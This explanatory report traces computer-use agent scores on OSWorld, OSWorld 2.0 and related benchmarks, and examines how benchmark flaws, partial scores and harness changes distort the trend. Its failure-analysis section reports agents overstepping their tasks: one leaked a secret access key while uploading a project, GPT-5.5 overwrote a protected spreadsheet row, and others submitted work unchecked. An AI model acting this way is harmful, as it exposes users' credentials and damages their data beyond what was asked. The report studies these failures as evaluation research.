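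The models would also have to be good enough to complete some of the tasks. IDEFICS, an open model with 80 billion parameters based on Flamingo's design, completed only 7 of VisualWebArena's 910 tasks when given screenshots and the accessibility tree. Most models in the training studies are far smaller, so without training in computer use they would probably all score close to zero, regardless of when images were added to their training.

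## OSWorld from 2024 to 2026: from 12 to 86 percent

The best agent on OSWorld completed 12.24 percent of the tasks in April 2024. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0 percent, above the human score of 72.36 percent. On a scale that makes gains at different levels comparable, OSWorld scores rose more than three times as fast as VisualWebArena scores did from GPT-4V to GPT-4o. Developers had begun training models specifically to use computers, the models reasoned more before acting, and testers let them take more steps. The rise looks larger than it was because the benchmark was repaired and agents could bypass the graphical interface, but broken tasks and overly strict checks hide some progress.

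### The scores by date

The first large gain came in October 2024, when Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and let developers use it to control a computer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the model scored 14.9 percent from screenshots alone, compared with 7.8 percent for the next-best system. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.5 percent. That whole range is far above the 5 percent that GPT-4V and GPT-4o had scored from screenshots. Claude scored 22.0 percent with an improved prompt and a limit of 50 steps instead of 15.

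Three months later, OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported 38.1 percent for the model behind Operator, the company's agent for using websites. The score rose as OpenAI allowed the model more steps.

In July 2025, XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, announced in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* that it had repaired many of the benchmark's tasks and checks. The lab also began testing other developers' agents itself, which makes the official scores since then easier to compare. Testers may leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive, and most do, so the usual total is now 361.

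Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the official results up to 7 August 2026. These results are close to Anthropic's own figures for 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* gives 61.4 percent for that model, up from 42.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 four months earlier. The official tests, with a limit of 100 steps, gave 62.9 and 41.4 percent.

The official results don't include every important model. OpenAI reported the GPT-5.4 score itself, according to Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results. The Claude Opus 4.8 score comes from *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026), which also reports scores for two new models from the Chinese company Alibaba. XLANG Lab maintains OSWorld and helped develop one of the highest-scoring models on it.

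| Date | Agent | Success rate (%) | Step limit | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 with accessibility tree | 12.24 | 15 | Original | Xie and colleagues |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9 | 15 | Original | Anthropic |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0 | 50 | Original | Anthropic |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1 | Several | Original | OpenAI |
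| July 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 31.3 | 50 | Verified | Official results |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9 | 50 | Verified | Official results |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9 | 100 | Verified | Official results |
| – | **Human score, measured in 2024** | **72.36** | – | Original | Xie and colleagues |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6 | 100 | Verified | Official results |
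| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1 | 100 | Verified | Official results |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0 | – | Verified | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4 | 100 | Verified | Official results |
| By August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4 | – | Verified | *Qwen-CUA* |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4 | 100 | Verified | Official results |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0 | 100 | Verified | Official results |
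| August 2026 | Qwen-CUA-Max | 87.6 | – | Verified | *Qwen-CUA* |

The highest official score is 90.2 percent, which the Intelligence-Indeed Agent reached in July 2026. It is an agent program rather than a single model, and it can also run code directly.

The date when agents passed the human score of 72.36 percent depends on which results count. TheAGI reported 76.26 percent for its OSAgent in October 2025, according to Steel.dev. The first official score above the human one came in December 2025 from Agent S3, which chose between ten attempts at each task. In February 2026, an agent program built on Claude Opus 4.5 reached 74.5 percent with one attempt per task, but it could also run code. In the official results, the first models to pass the human score with one attempt per task and without running code were Kimi K2.6 (73.1 percent) and Holo3 (80.4 percent), both in April 2026. OpenAI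 had reported 75.0 percent for GPT-5.4 earlier that year.

The human score is only a rough standard. Xie and colleagues measured it on the original tasks, with students who hadn't used the programs before, and XLANG Lab kept using it for the repaired version. Some of the students' failures probably came from faulty or unclear tasks, so people might do better on the repaired ones. The success rate also doesn't measure speed. *cua-speedrun* (2026) cites an earlier study, OSWorld-Human, which found that agents took longer than people.

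### What changed in the systems

OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent provides the best evidence for the value of training in computer use. OpenAI says it combines GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. GPT-4o had completed 5.03 percent of the original tasks from plain screenshots within 15 steps. The Computer-Using Agent completed 26.0 percent of the repaired tasks with the same limit. The two sets of tasks differ, and the extra training may have improved how the model reads screens as well as how it plans. But a model with GPT-4o's vision could evidently do more than GPT-4o's low score in 2024 suggested.

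OpenAI found that the agent still struggled with unfamiliar interfaces, often resorting to trial and error. It succeeded in four out of ten attempts to format a short text in an online editor it hadn't used much in training, compared with ten out of ten attempts to create a shopping list in a to-do app.

Developers also trained models on recordings of people using computers, which captured the screen and the person's action at each step. In mid-2025, XLANG Lab considered UI-TARS and OpenCUA the most successful models with published technical details, and it attributed their success mainly to large collections of these recordings. Few such recordings were publicly available, and most of those covered phones and websites instead of desktops.

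*Qwen-CUA* gives an unusually full account of how a developer combines recordings with reinforcement learning. The model sees only screenshots and acts only through the mouse and keyboard. After training on demonstrations, it learns from its own attempts:

1. The developers create about 40,000 tasks, each with a fixed starting state and a script that checks the result. Many take place on imitation websites that the developers can reset.
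2. The current model tries each task eight times. The developers keep only the tasks on which it succeeds at least once and fails at least once. If every attempt has the same result, the model can't learn which choices made the difference.
3. The model makes a group of new attempts at each remaining task, and the script gives attempt *i* a reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub> between 0 and 1.
4. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group, *r̄*. It calculates the advantage *A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r̄*) / (*σ* + *δ*), where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards and *δ* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
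5. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If two out of eight attempts succeed, for example, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the model learns more from each rare success than from each failure.

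The developers repeat the whole process several times, and after each round they collect new demonstrations for tasks the model still fails. The resulting model scored 86.2 percent on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3 percent for Alibaba's earlier Qwen3.7. Reinforcement learning in the final round raised the score on a separate set of test tasks only from 73.4 to 77.0 percent, so the demonstrations and earlier rounds probably also mattered a great deal. A version with more than a trillion parameters scored 87.6 percent, only 1.4 points more than the standard model with 397 billion.

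Reasoning helped even models without this kind of training. OpenAI's o3 reasons at length before it answers, and XLANG Lab describes such models as not specifically trained for computer use. Paired with Jedi, the grounding model that had raised GPT-4o's score, o3 completed 42.4 percent of the tasks within 15 steps and 51.0 percent within 100. GPT-4o with Jedi had completed 22.7 and 27.0 percent of the original tasks. Since Jedi located the elements in both cases, most of the difference probably came from better planning, though the repairs to the benchmark may explain some of it. Without Jedi, o3 completed only 23.0 percent within 100 steps, so good reasoning didn't make up for poor grounding.

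However, more reasoning brings diminishing returns. According to *Qwen-CUA*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.0 percent when it wrote about 3,600 tokens per task and 83.3 percent when it wrote 21,800.

Higher step limits also raised scores, much more for some models than for others. The official results below are success rates in percent, mostly from single runs.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
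|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 26.0 | 31.3 | 30.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2 | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 58.1 | 62.9 |

Raising the step limit from 15 to 100 added 8.5 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score and 20 points to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But the research group Epoch AI reports that the median task takes six clicks, keyboard commands or text entries if the user makes no mistakes, and only about 12 percent take more than 20. The extra steps therefore seem to help mainly by letting an agent explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. GPT-4V rarely recovered from a bad click, so it would probably have gained less from a higher limit.

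Better agent programs also continued to raise scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1 percent in the official test, and Pointer, an agent program that also lets the model run code, raised this to 81.5 percent. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6 percent with one attempt at each task and scored 69.9 percent when it could choose among ten attempts.

### The pace in log-odds

Percentage points are a poor measure of progress over such a wide range. Going from 50 to 60 percent removes a fifth of the failures, while going from 86 to 96 percent removes more than two thirds of them. Log-odds take this into account. For a success rate *p*, the log-odds are

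*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A rate of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and each additional unit multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by about 2.7. For OSWorld, the change from April 2024 to August 2026 is

ln(0.86 / 0.14) − ln(0.1224 / 0.8776) = 1.82 − (−1.97) ≈ 3.8.

Over 28 months, that is about 1.6 units a year. For the change from GPT-4V to GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, the same calculation gives

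ln(0.1978 / 0.8022) − ln(0.1637 / 0.8363) = −1.40 − (−1.63) ≈ 0.23.

GPT-4o came out about six months after the GPT-4V preview, so the pace on VisualWebArena was just under 0.5 units a year. If the tasks are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.4 to 1.8 units a year for OSWorld and 0 to 0.9 for VisualWebArena. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to which tasks happened to be chosen.

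But a percentage point on one benchmark doesn't necessarily represent the same improvement in ability as a percentage point on another. When many tasks are about equally difficult, a small improvement can bring most of them within reach at once, so the score changes more than it would if their difficulty varied widely. Good grounding also helps more on OSWorld than on VisualWebArena, because VisualWebArena agents choose elements by number.

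The two calculations also measure different things. The VisualWebArena figure compares two OpenAI models in the same agent program. The OSWorld figure compares the best agent of 2024 with another company's model that received different input and was allowed up to 100 steps instead of 15. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, raising the step limit from 15 to 100 alone added 0.8 units.

Keeping more of these conditions the same hardly changes the pace on OSWorld. With a limit of 15 steps, Anthropic's Sonnet models rose from 14.9 percent in October 2024 to 42.9 percent for the model released in September 2025. That is 1.5 units in 11 months, or about 1.6 a year, although the benchmark was repaired in between. In the official tests of the repaired benchmark, with a limit of 100 steps, scores also rose by 1.5 units, from 35.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 72.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out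 about a year later.

Progress was slow on both benchmarks in early 2024 and much faster afterwards, so the difference between them mostly reflects the periods compared. On OSWorld, replacing GPT-4V with GPT-4o brought no gain. On VisualWebArena, the later agent built on GPT-5 scored 52.9 percent, which is 1.5 units above GPT-4o. GPT-5 came out 15 months after GPT-4o, so the pace was at most about 1.2 units a year, and some of the gain came from a better agent program.

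### What inflates the trend

The July 2025 repairs probably raised later scores. About ten people spent two months on some 300 reported problems. Some websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors. In other tasks, the set-up could go wrong before the agent started. One task was to paste a picture at the cursor in a document, and a script placed the cursor by pressing the down key eight times. If the document hadn't finished loading, the cursor ended up in the wrong place.

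Other checks rejected correct work. An instruction to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document didn't cover the empty line between them, so XLANG Lab decided that the check should accept either choice. The lab also found tasks it had wrongly marked as impossible, such as changing the background of VS Code, which an agent could do by installing an extension. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the checks and edited instructions only when necessary, but Epoch AI found that the update affected most of the instructions. By the time of Epoch's review, when the best score was almost 70 percent, XLANG Lab had changed roughly another 10 percent of the instructions.

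These repairs can't account for much of the rise. If a fifth of the tasks had been impossible to pass in 2024, the best agent's score of 12.24 percent on all tasks would have been 15.3 percent on the valid ones. Starting from that score would reduce the gain in log-odds from 3.8 to about 3.5. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, the one model with a prominent score on each version, did worse on the repaired one. OpenAI reported 38.1 percent on the original version, and the official rerun on the repaired version gave 31.3 percent.

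Differences in set-up may explain that drop. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) reports that the company moved the dock, the bar of program icons, from the left of the screen to the right because this improved performance. Developers can also improve their agent programs for the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5 percent with Anthropic's revised program and 72.1 percent in the official test. That difference, 0.35 units, is larger than the gain from GPT-4V to GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. A trend that starts with one research group's simple agent and ends with developers' own results will therefore overstate how much the models improved. Claude Fable 5's 86.0 percent comes from the official results, which reduces this problem.

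Agents can also do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface it was designed to test. Epoch AI examined every task and found that about 15 percent require only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In a further 30 percent, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. For example, one task asks the agent to fill the blank cells in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. Instead of using the spreadsheet program, an agent can write a few lines of code that edit the file. Excluding agents that have a separate tool for running code doesn't prevent this, because a model with only a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal. Epoch saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets even though its agent program had no separate tool for running code.

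Some of the rise in OSWorld scores therefore reflects better coding, but not all of it. Even if Claude Fable 5 completed every task in the 45 percent that need little or no clicking, it must have completed about 75 percent of the remaining tasks to reach 86 percent overall. The best agent of 2024 can't have completed more than 22 percent of those remaining tasks, even if all its successes were among them. Under these extreme assumptions, the gain on tasks that need the graphical interface is still 2.3 units, or about 1.0 a year, which is twice the pace from GPT-4V to GPT-4o on VisualWebArena.

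Training on the benchmark's own tasks could inflate scores too. The tasks and their solutions are public, and Epoch AI rates the risk of contamination as medium. It knew of no agent that had looked up the answers during a test. Some researchers openly train on the tasks. *ComputerSD* (2026) uses 222 of the 361 tasks for both training and testing, and keeps the other 139 for a test on unfamiliar programs. A score on those 222 reflects practice as well as general skill. Readers can't tell from the leading companies' scores how much their models practised on the same or very similar tasks.

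Checks that accept bad work also inflate scores. In one task, the user asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet. The check tests only whether the zoom level has gone down from 260 percent, so an agent passes even if it zooms out to an unreadable 10 percent.

### What hides progress

Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10 percent of OSWorld's tasks. In one, the reference answer for a calculation was 24.93, while Epoch got 25.27. In another, the user asks for rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the check also requires the agent to set both times to noon, which isn't in the instruction. About 10 percent of the tasks also depend on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible when a site changes.

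Such faults matter more as agents improve. If 10 percent of the tasks were impossible to pass, an agent that scored 12.24 percent would have completed 13.6 percent of the valid ones, which raises its result by about 0.1 units. An agent that scored 86 percent would have completed 95.6 percent of the valid ones, which raises its result by more than 1.2 units. The gain between them would be about 4.9 units instead of 3.8. This is an extreme case, because some of the errors Epoch found make tasks too easy, and the Intelligence-Indeed Agent's score of 90.2 percent suggests that an agent can pass some of the faulty tasks. But scores near the top of the scale are clearly less informative about differences between models.

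Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often benchmarks reject correct work. They reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning from 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model judged every run separately. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 of those on which they agreed.

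The verdict was wrong in 15.3 percent of the 150 runs. In 10.7 percent of runs the agent had completed the task, and in 4.7 percent the task was broken. For OSWorld, 10 of 57 verdicts (17.5 percent) were wrong. In eight of these runs the agent had found a valid solution that the check didn't recognise, and in two the task was broken. One task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

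If the same share of Claude Fable 5's failures were wrongly scored, its true success rate would be about 88.5 percent instead of 86.0. That estimate is very uncertain. With only 57 OSWorld runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate is about 10 to 29 percent. The judges also often disagreed on the 104 runs that people reviewed, and the share they considered wrongly scored ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 percent. Most importantly, Dong and colleagues didn't examine any passing runs. False passes could equal or outnumber the false failures, so the audit doesn't justify raising any model's score.

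In the audit, Dong and colleagues also looked for the earliest mistake that caused each of the 122 genuine failures. Only nine of these mistakes were grounding errors, such as clicking in the wrong place. The most common problem, in 36 runs, was repeating an action that had no effect. In one case, the agent clicked the same "ALL RESULTS" button 27 times. By contrast, Xie and colleagues had found misplaced clicks in more than 75 percent of GPT-4V's failed runs on OSWorld. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Xie and colleagues counted every misplaced click, while Dong and colleagues counted only the decisive mistake in each run. The newer study also included several web benchmarks, where grounding is often easier.

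### The same models on new desktop tasks

New tasks can help check whether high scores on OSWorld reflect general skill. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tests 14 models on 305 tasks designed to be longer and less familiar than the originals. On average, a task has 9.2 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order, and uses 3.45 programs, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld. Some tasks use rarely tested programs, such as an archive manager, and others run on versions of Linux that look and work differently from OSWorld's.

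Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the screenshots and actions from the whole run instead of checking the final state with a script. An agent passes if it completes every subgoal that human reviewers considered possible. The model's verdicts on whether a subgoal was completed matched those of human annotators 94.1 percent of the time, close to the 95.6 percent agreement between people. This method avoids rejecting solutions that a script didn't allow for, but it introduces the judge's own errors.

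Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7 percent of the new tasks, compared with 83.4 percent on OSWorld-Verified. Because the new tasks are harder and scored differently, the drop doesn't measure how much OSWorld exaggerates the model's ability. If anything, a drop of only 0.5 units on longer and less familiar tasks suggests that most of its skill is general. Claude Opus 5 did about as well on the unfamiliar versions of Linux (74.7 percent) as on the whole benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 77.7 percent, but a two-point difference on 305 tasks could easily be chance.

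MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, did much worse. Its score fell from 75.2 percent on OSWorld-Verified to 28.9 percent, a drop of 2.0 units. On the unfamiliar versions of Linux it completed only 10.1 percent of the tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that open-weight models may have had little training outside the standard version of Ubuntu that OSWorld uses. That can't be the only reason, because MiniMax M3 also completed just 40.2 percent of the tasks in rarely tested programs. It often missed what it was trying to click on, and only 39.0 percent of its clicks brought it closer to completing a subgoal, compared with 89.0 percent for Claude Opus 5.

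On OSWorld-Verified, the two models were only eight points apart. Models with similar scores there can evidently differ greatly in how well they handle unfamiliar software, so the rise to 75 percent and beyond means more for some models than for others.

Scores on the new tasks also confirm that models of about the same size improved quickly. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 122 billion parameters, completed 16.7 percent of the tasks, while Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, with 125 billion, completed 55.1 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to better training. An earlier OSWorld result fits this explanation. A model that OpenAI built on GPT-4o's vision and trained to use a computer scored several times as high as GPT-4o.

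## OSWorld 2.0: longer tasks and lower scores

Claude Opus 4.8 completed more than 83 percent of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, but only 20.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a successor released in June 2026. The new tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. They have 27 checks on average, and an agent must pass every check to complete a task. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 41.7 percent on a modified version of the test. Companies often publish the average share of checks passed instead, and this partial score is usually about twice the completion rate. Comparing an older model's completion rate with a newer model's partial score makes progress look much faster than it was.

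### Why XLANG Lab built a successor

XLANG Lab developed the new benchmark with many collaborators. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that scores above 80 percent made computer use look largely solved, even though the tasks behind those scores were short and rarely involved more than two programs.

| | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 369 | 108 |
| Median time for a person | About 2 minutes | About 1.6 hours |
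| Average agent actions per task | About 30 | 318 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Average programs and services used per task | 1.35 | 2.44 |

The benchmark includes 31 imitation websites, such as an email service, a bank and a team chat. The researchers host these sites themselves to avoid the problems that live sites caused in the first OSWorld. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. In others, the agent can question a simulated user, a language model that answers only from a fixed set of facts.

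Trained annotators wrote about 90 percent of the tasks. They learned the software from tutorials and documentation, and took task ideas from online discussions and their own work. Interviews with professionals produced good tasks, but few of them, because the interviews were expensive.

### One expense claim

One task begins with the request "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system." ExpenseFlow imitates an old-fashioned company portal, and its guidelines are already open on screen. The agent has to read them to find the right account codes and learn which documents to upload.

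The receipts and e-tickets are in the user's email, the travel charges are in an online bank account, and the user's employee details appear only in an earlier expense report. The agent has to work out the correct amount from messy receipts and trace the orders through the email and bank records. If a new email changes the claim partway through, the agent must revisit its earlier decisions. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can't resolve alone, so it should ask the user before submitting.

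Claude Opus 4.7 kept track of much of the evidence throughout this long process, but it submitted the claim with some errors in the details of the daily allowance and the attachments.

OSWorld 2.0 gives every attempt two scores. Full completion, which Yuan and colleagues call binary completion, requires the agent to pass every checkpoint. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, in any order. If the expense claim had 27 equally weighted checkpoints and an agent failed two of them, it would get a partial score of 93 percent but a zero for full completion.

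Scripts check most of the results. A language model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits its context, and its judgments account for 11.5 percent of the total score.

Small risks of error add up over many checkpoints, as they do over long sequences of actions. An agent with an independent 95 percent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete about 25 percent of such tasks. In practice, the results are not independent, because one early mistake can make the agent fail several checkpoints, while on a good run it can pass them all.

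### The launch results

All the models worked from plain screenshots and had a limit of 500 steps. The Claude models and GPT-5.5 ran at their highest reasoning setting. The first three models in the table could take several actions in one step, such as clicking a box, typing and pressing Enter, while the others took one action per step.

| Model | Full completion (%) | Partial score (%) | Actions per task | Cost per task |
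|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | 482 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | 597 | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | 150 | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 41.5 | 253 | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6 | 22.3 | 327 | $2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6 | 22.1 | 179 | $7 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8 | 21.5 | 174 | $4 |

Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed about 22 of the 108 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 14. With so few tasks, this gap could be due to chance, as its *z*-score is about 1.5 on the simple test used for the other benchmarks. GPT-5.5 completed about the same share of tasks with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. It averaged only 95 steps, so it usually stopped long before the highest limit.

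The two scores can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks. More reasoning can also raise one score without raising the other. According to Steel.dev, Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9 to 41.5 percent when its reasoning setting was raised from medium to maximum, but its full completion fell from 9.3 to 8.3 percent, a difference of one task.

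Claude Opus 4.8's partial score must have averaged about 43 percent on the tasks it didn't complete. Most of those attempts were therefore probably far from complete, unlike the expense claim with two errors.

Full completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed any task that takes more than 163 minutes.

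But short tasks weren't necessarily easy for agents. The models' average partial score was above 70 percent on only 11 percent of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, and below 30 percent on 44 percent of them. These percentages could come from as few as nine tasks, so they are very uncertain.

### How the agents failed

Misplaced clicks were common in GPT-4V's failed runs on the first OSWorld. On OSWorld 2.0, Yuan and colleagues found that the agents could usually operate the programs and write code, but often lost track of what the task required. They forgot instructions about file formats or names, overlooked new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it.

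In one task, the agent must process purchase requests and record the approved ones in a spreadsheet. While it is reading one request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one colleague's approval of a purchase.

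These mistakes fit a broader difference between the two models. GPT-5.5 spent 78 percent of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these methods and the graphical interface. Yuan and colleagues analysed only one run per model, so they use these figures to describe the models' behaviour, not to explain the scores.

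Agents had the most trouble with information that the instructions didn't provide directly, such as the employee details in the old expense report. They also struggled to keep track of many items, choose between conflicting records and respond to changes. Every model spent less than 7 percent of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

Some failures still involved seeing and clicking. On an imitation hotel booking site, a pop-up advertisement keeps moving. An agent can correctly locate the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. The agent would need to act faster or predict where the button was going, since better grounding in a single screenshot wouldn't solve this.

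In a task using FreeCAD, a program for designing physical parts, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. Such errors are easy to miss without measuring the result.

Longer tasks also gave agents more opportunity to cause harm. In one task, an agent uploaded a software project as requested but also published a secret access key that was in one of the files. As on the first OSWorld, agents sometimes bypassed the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about a third of their runs, for example by reading a website's internal data through the browser.

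### Scores since the launch

The 20.6 percent in the paper's abstract was out of date within about two months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, lists computer use among the areas where the model improved most over Fable 5. According to Steel.dev, Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7 percent of the tasks and had a partial score of 77.9 percent, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading.

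OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6 percent for the model but no figure for full completion. OpenAI used the offline subset, which leaves out tasks that need internet access. This subset has 82 of the 108 tasks in the benchmark's August release, according to *RSIAgent* (2026).

The table shows the main scores that Steel.dev had collected by 27 November 2026, along with the Claude Opus 5 result from Anthropic's modified test. Steel.dev did not yet have scores for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out that month. Snorkel AI and Simular, two companies that ran some of the tests, also helped develop the benchmark.

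| Model or agent | Full completion (%) | Partial score (%) | Tested by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | Yuan and colleagues | June release, all tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | Snorkel AI | 500 steps |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 65.7 | OpenAI | Offline subset |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0 | 66.9 | Meta | Meta's own agent program |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4 | 68.3 | Snorkel AI | 500 steps |
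| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6 | 75.4 | Anthropic | Modified tasks and grading |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2 | Google | Offline subset, best of three runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6 | OpenAI | Offline subset |
| Sai | 28.3 | 73.0 | Simular | Simular's own agent program |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | Anthropic | Modified tasks and grading |

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were about equally good when compared indirectly, by their leads over Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's results, which Tabbit reproduces, Fable 5.1's partial score was 2.5 points higher than Opus 5's. On the offline subset, OpenAI gives Opus 5 a score of 70.2 percent, 2.4 points below GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1's reported score is more than five points above GPT-6 Astra's, but the two scores come from different tests.

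The modifications may also explain part of the rise in full completion. Opus 5 completed 31.4 percent of the tasks in Snorkel AI's test and 39.6 percent in Anthropic's. The rise from 20.6 percent for Opus 4.8 to 31.4 percent for Opus 5 is probably a better guide to progress than the rise to 41.7 percent, although the June and August releases also differ in their tasks and grading. The smaller rise has a *z*-score of about 1.8 if the tasks are independent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

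Some research groups also change the model that grades the results. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that runs on Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus and can use a terminal. The same model also simulated the user and judged the results that scripts couldn't check. Yuan and colleagues had used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles. Changing the judge can shift the score, as it did on WebVoyager.

### How a partial score creates a false jump

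From Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5.1, full completion rose by 21 points and the partial score by 23, and both gains include the effect of Anthropic's modifications. Comparing Opus 4.8's full completion of 20.6 percent with Fable 5.1's partial score of 77.9 percent mixes the two metrics and gives a misleading gain of 57 points.

Sai completed 28.25 percent of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks in full, so a person would have had to correct or finish almost three quarters of them. In the news article *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) called Sai's partial score a "success rate" and wrongly concluded that roughly three quarters of the tasks could run without human intervention.

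Comparing partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 with results from the first OSWorld makes the new benchmark look easier than it is. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4 percent on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed only 31.4 percent of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, where its partial score was 68.3 percent.

Partial scores are still useful because they can show improvement while full completion is close to zero, and they distinguish an agent that did most of a job from one that did nothing. But their value depends on what remains to be done. Correcting one wrong field in an expense claim might take a minute, while finding an error in a bracket design could take nearly as long as drawing it again.

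### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam tests a wider range of professional work. Dong and colleagues say it has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 fields, using software on both Windows and Linux. The agent can use graphical programs or a terminal, and graders compare the files it produces with hidden reference answers.

OSWorld 2.0 relies mostly on trained annotators for its tasks, whereas the tasks in Agents' Last Exam come from people who know the profession. The exam also lets agents choose their tools much as a professional would, but it tests less of their ability to use a graphical interface. Yuan and colleagues report that graphical software is the main tool in only 34 percent of its public tasks, and that the exam doesn't systematically test whether agents notice changes or ask the user for missing information.

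Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 47.5 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 46.9 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 46.7 percent for Qwen 4 on version 1.1 of the exam. These rates are too close to show which model is best.

Earlier results don't form a reliable trend. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* gives Claude Fable 5 a pass rate of 22.0 percent at the exam's launch, while OpenAI later listed the same model at 48.7 percent. The tasks, the agent program or the scoring probably changed between the two results. OpenAI also listed GPT-6 Astra at 59.3 percent, higher than the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored on version 1.1. These two figures may come from different sets of tasks, so the lower score doesn't mean the newer model is worse.

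### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do the work of its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees, using a list of requirements for each task.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October 2026, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average, which is also a partial score. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that work at this level still fails, because Epoch would reject it or return it for revision if an employee submitted it. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones.

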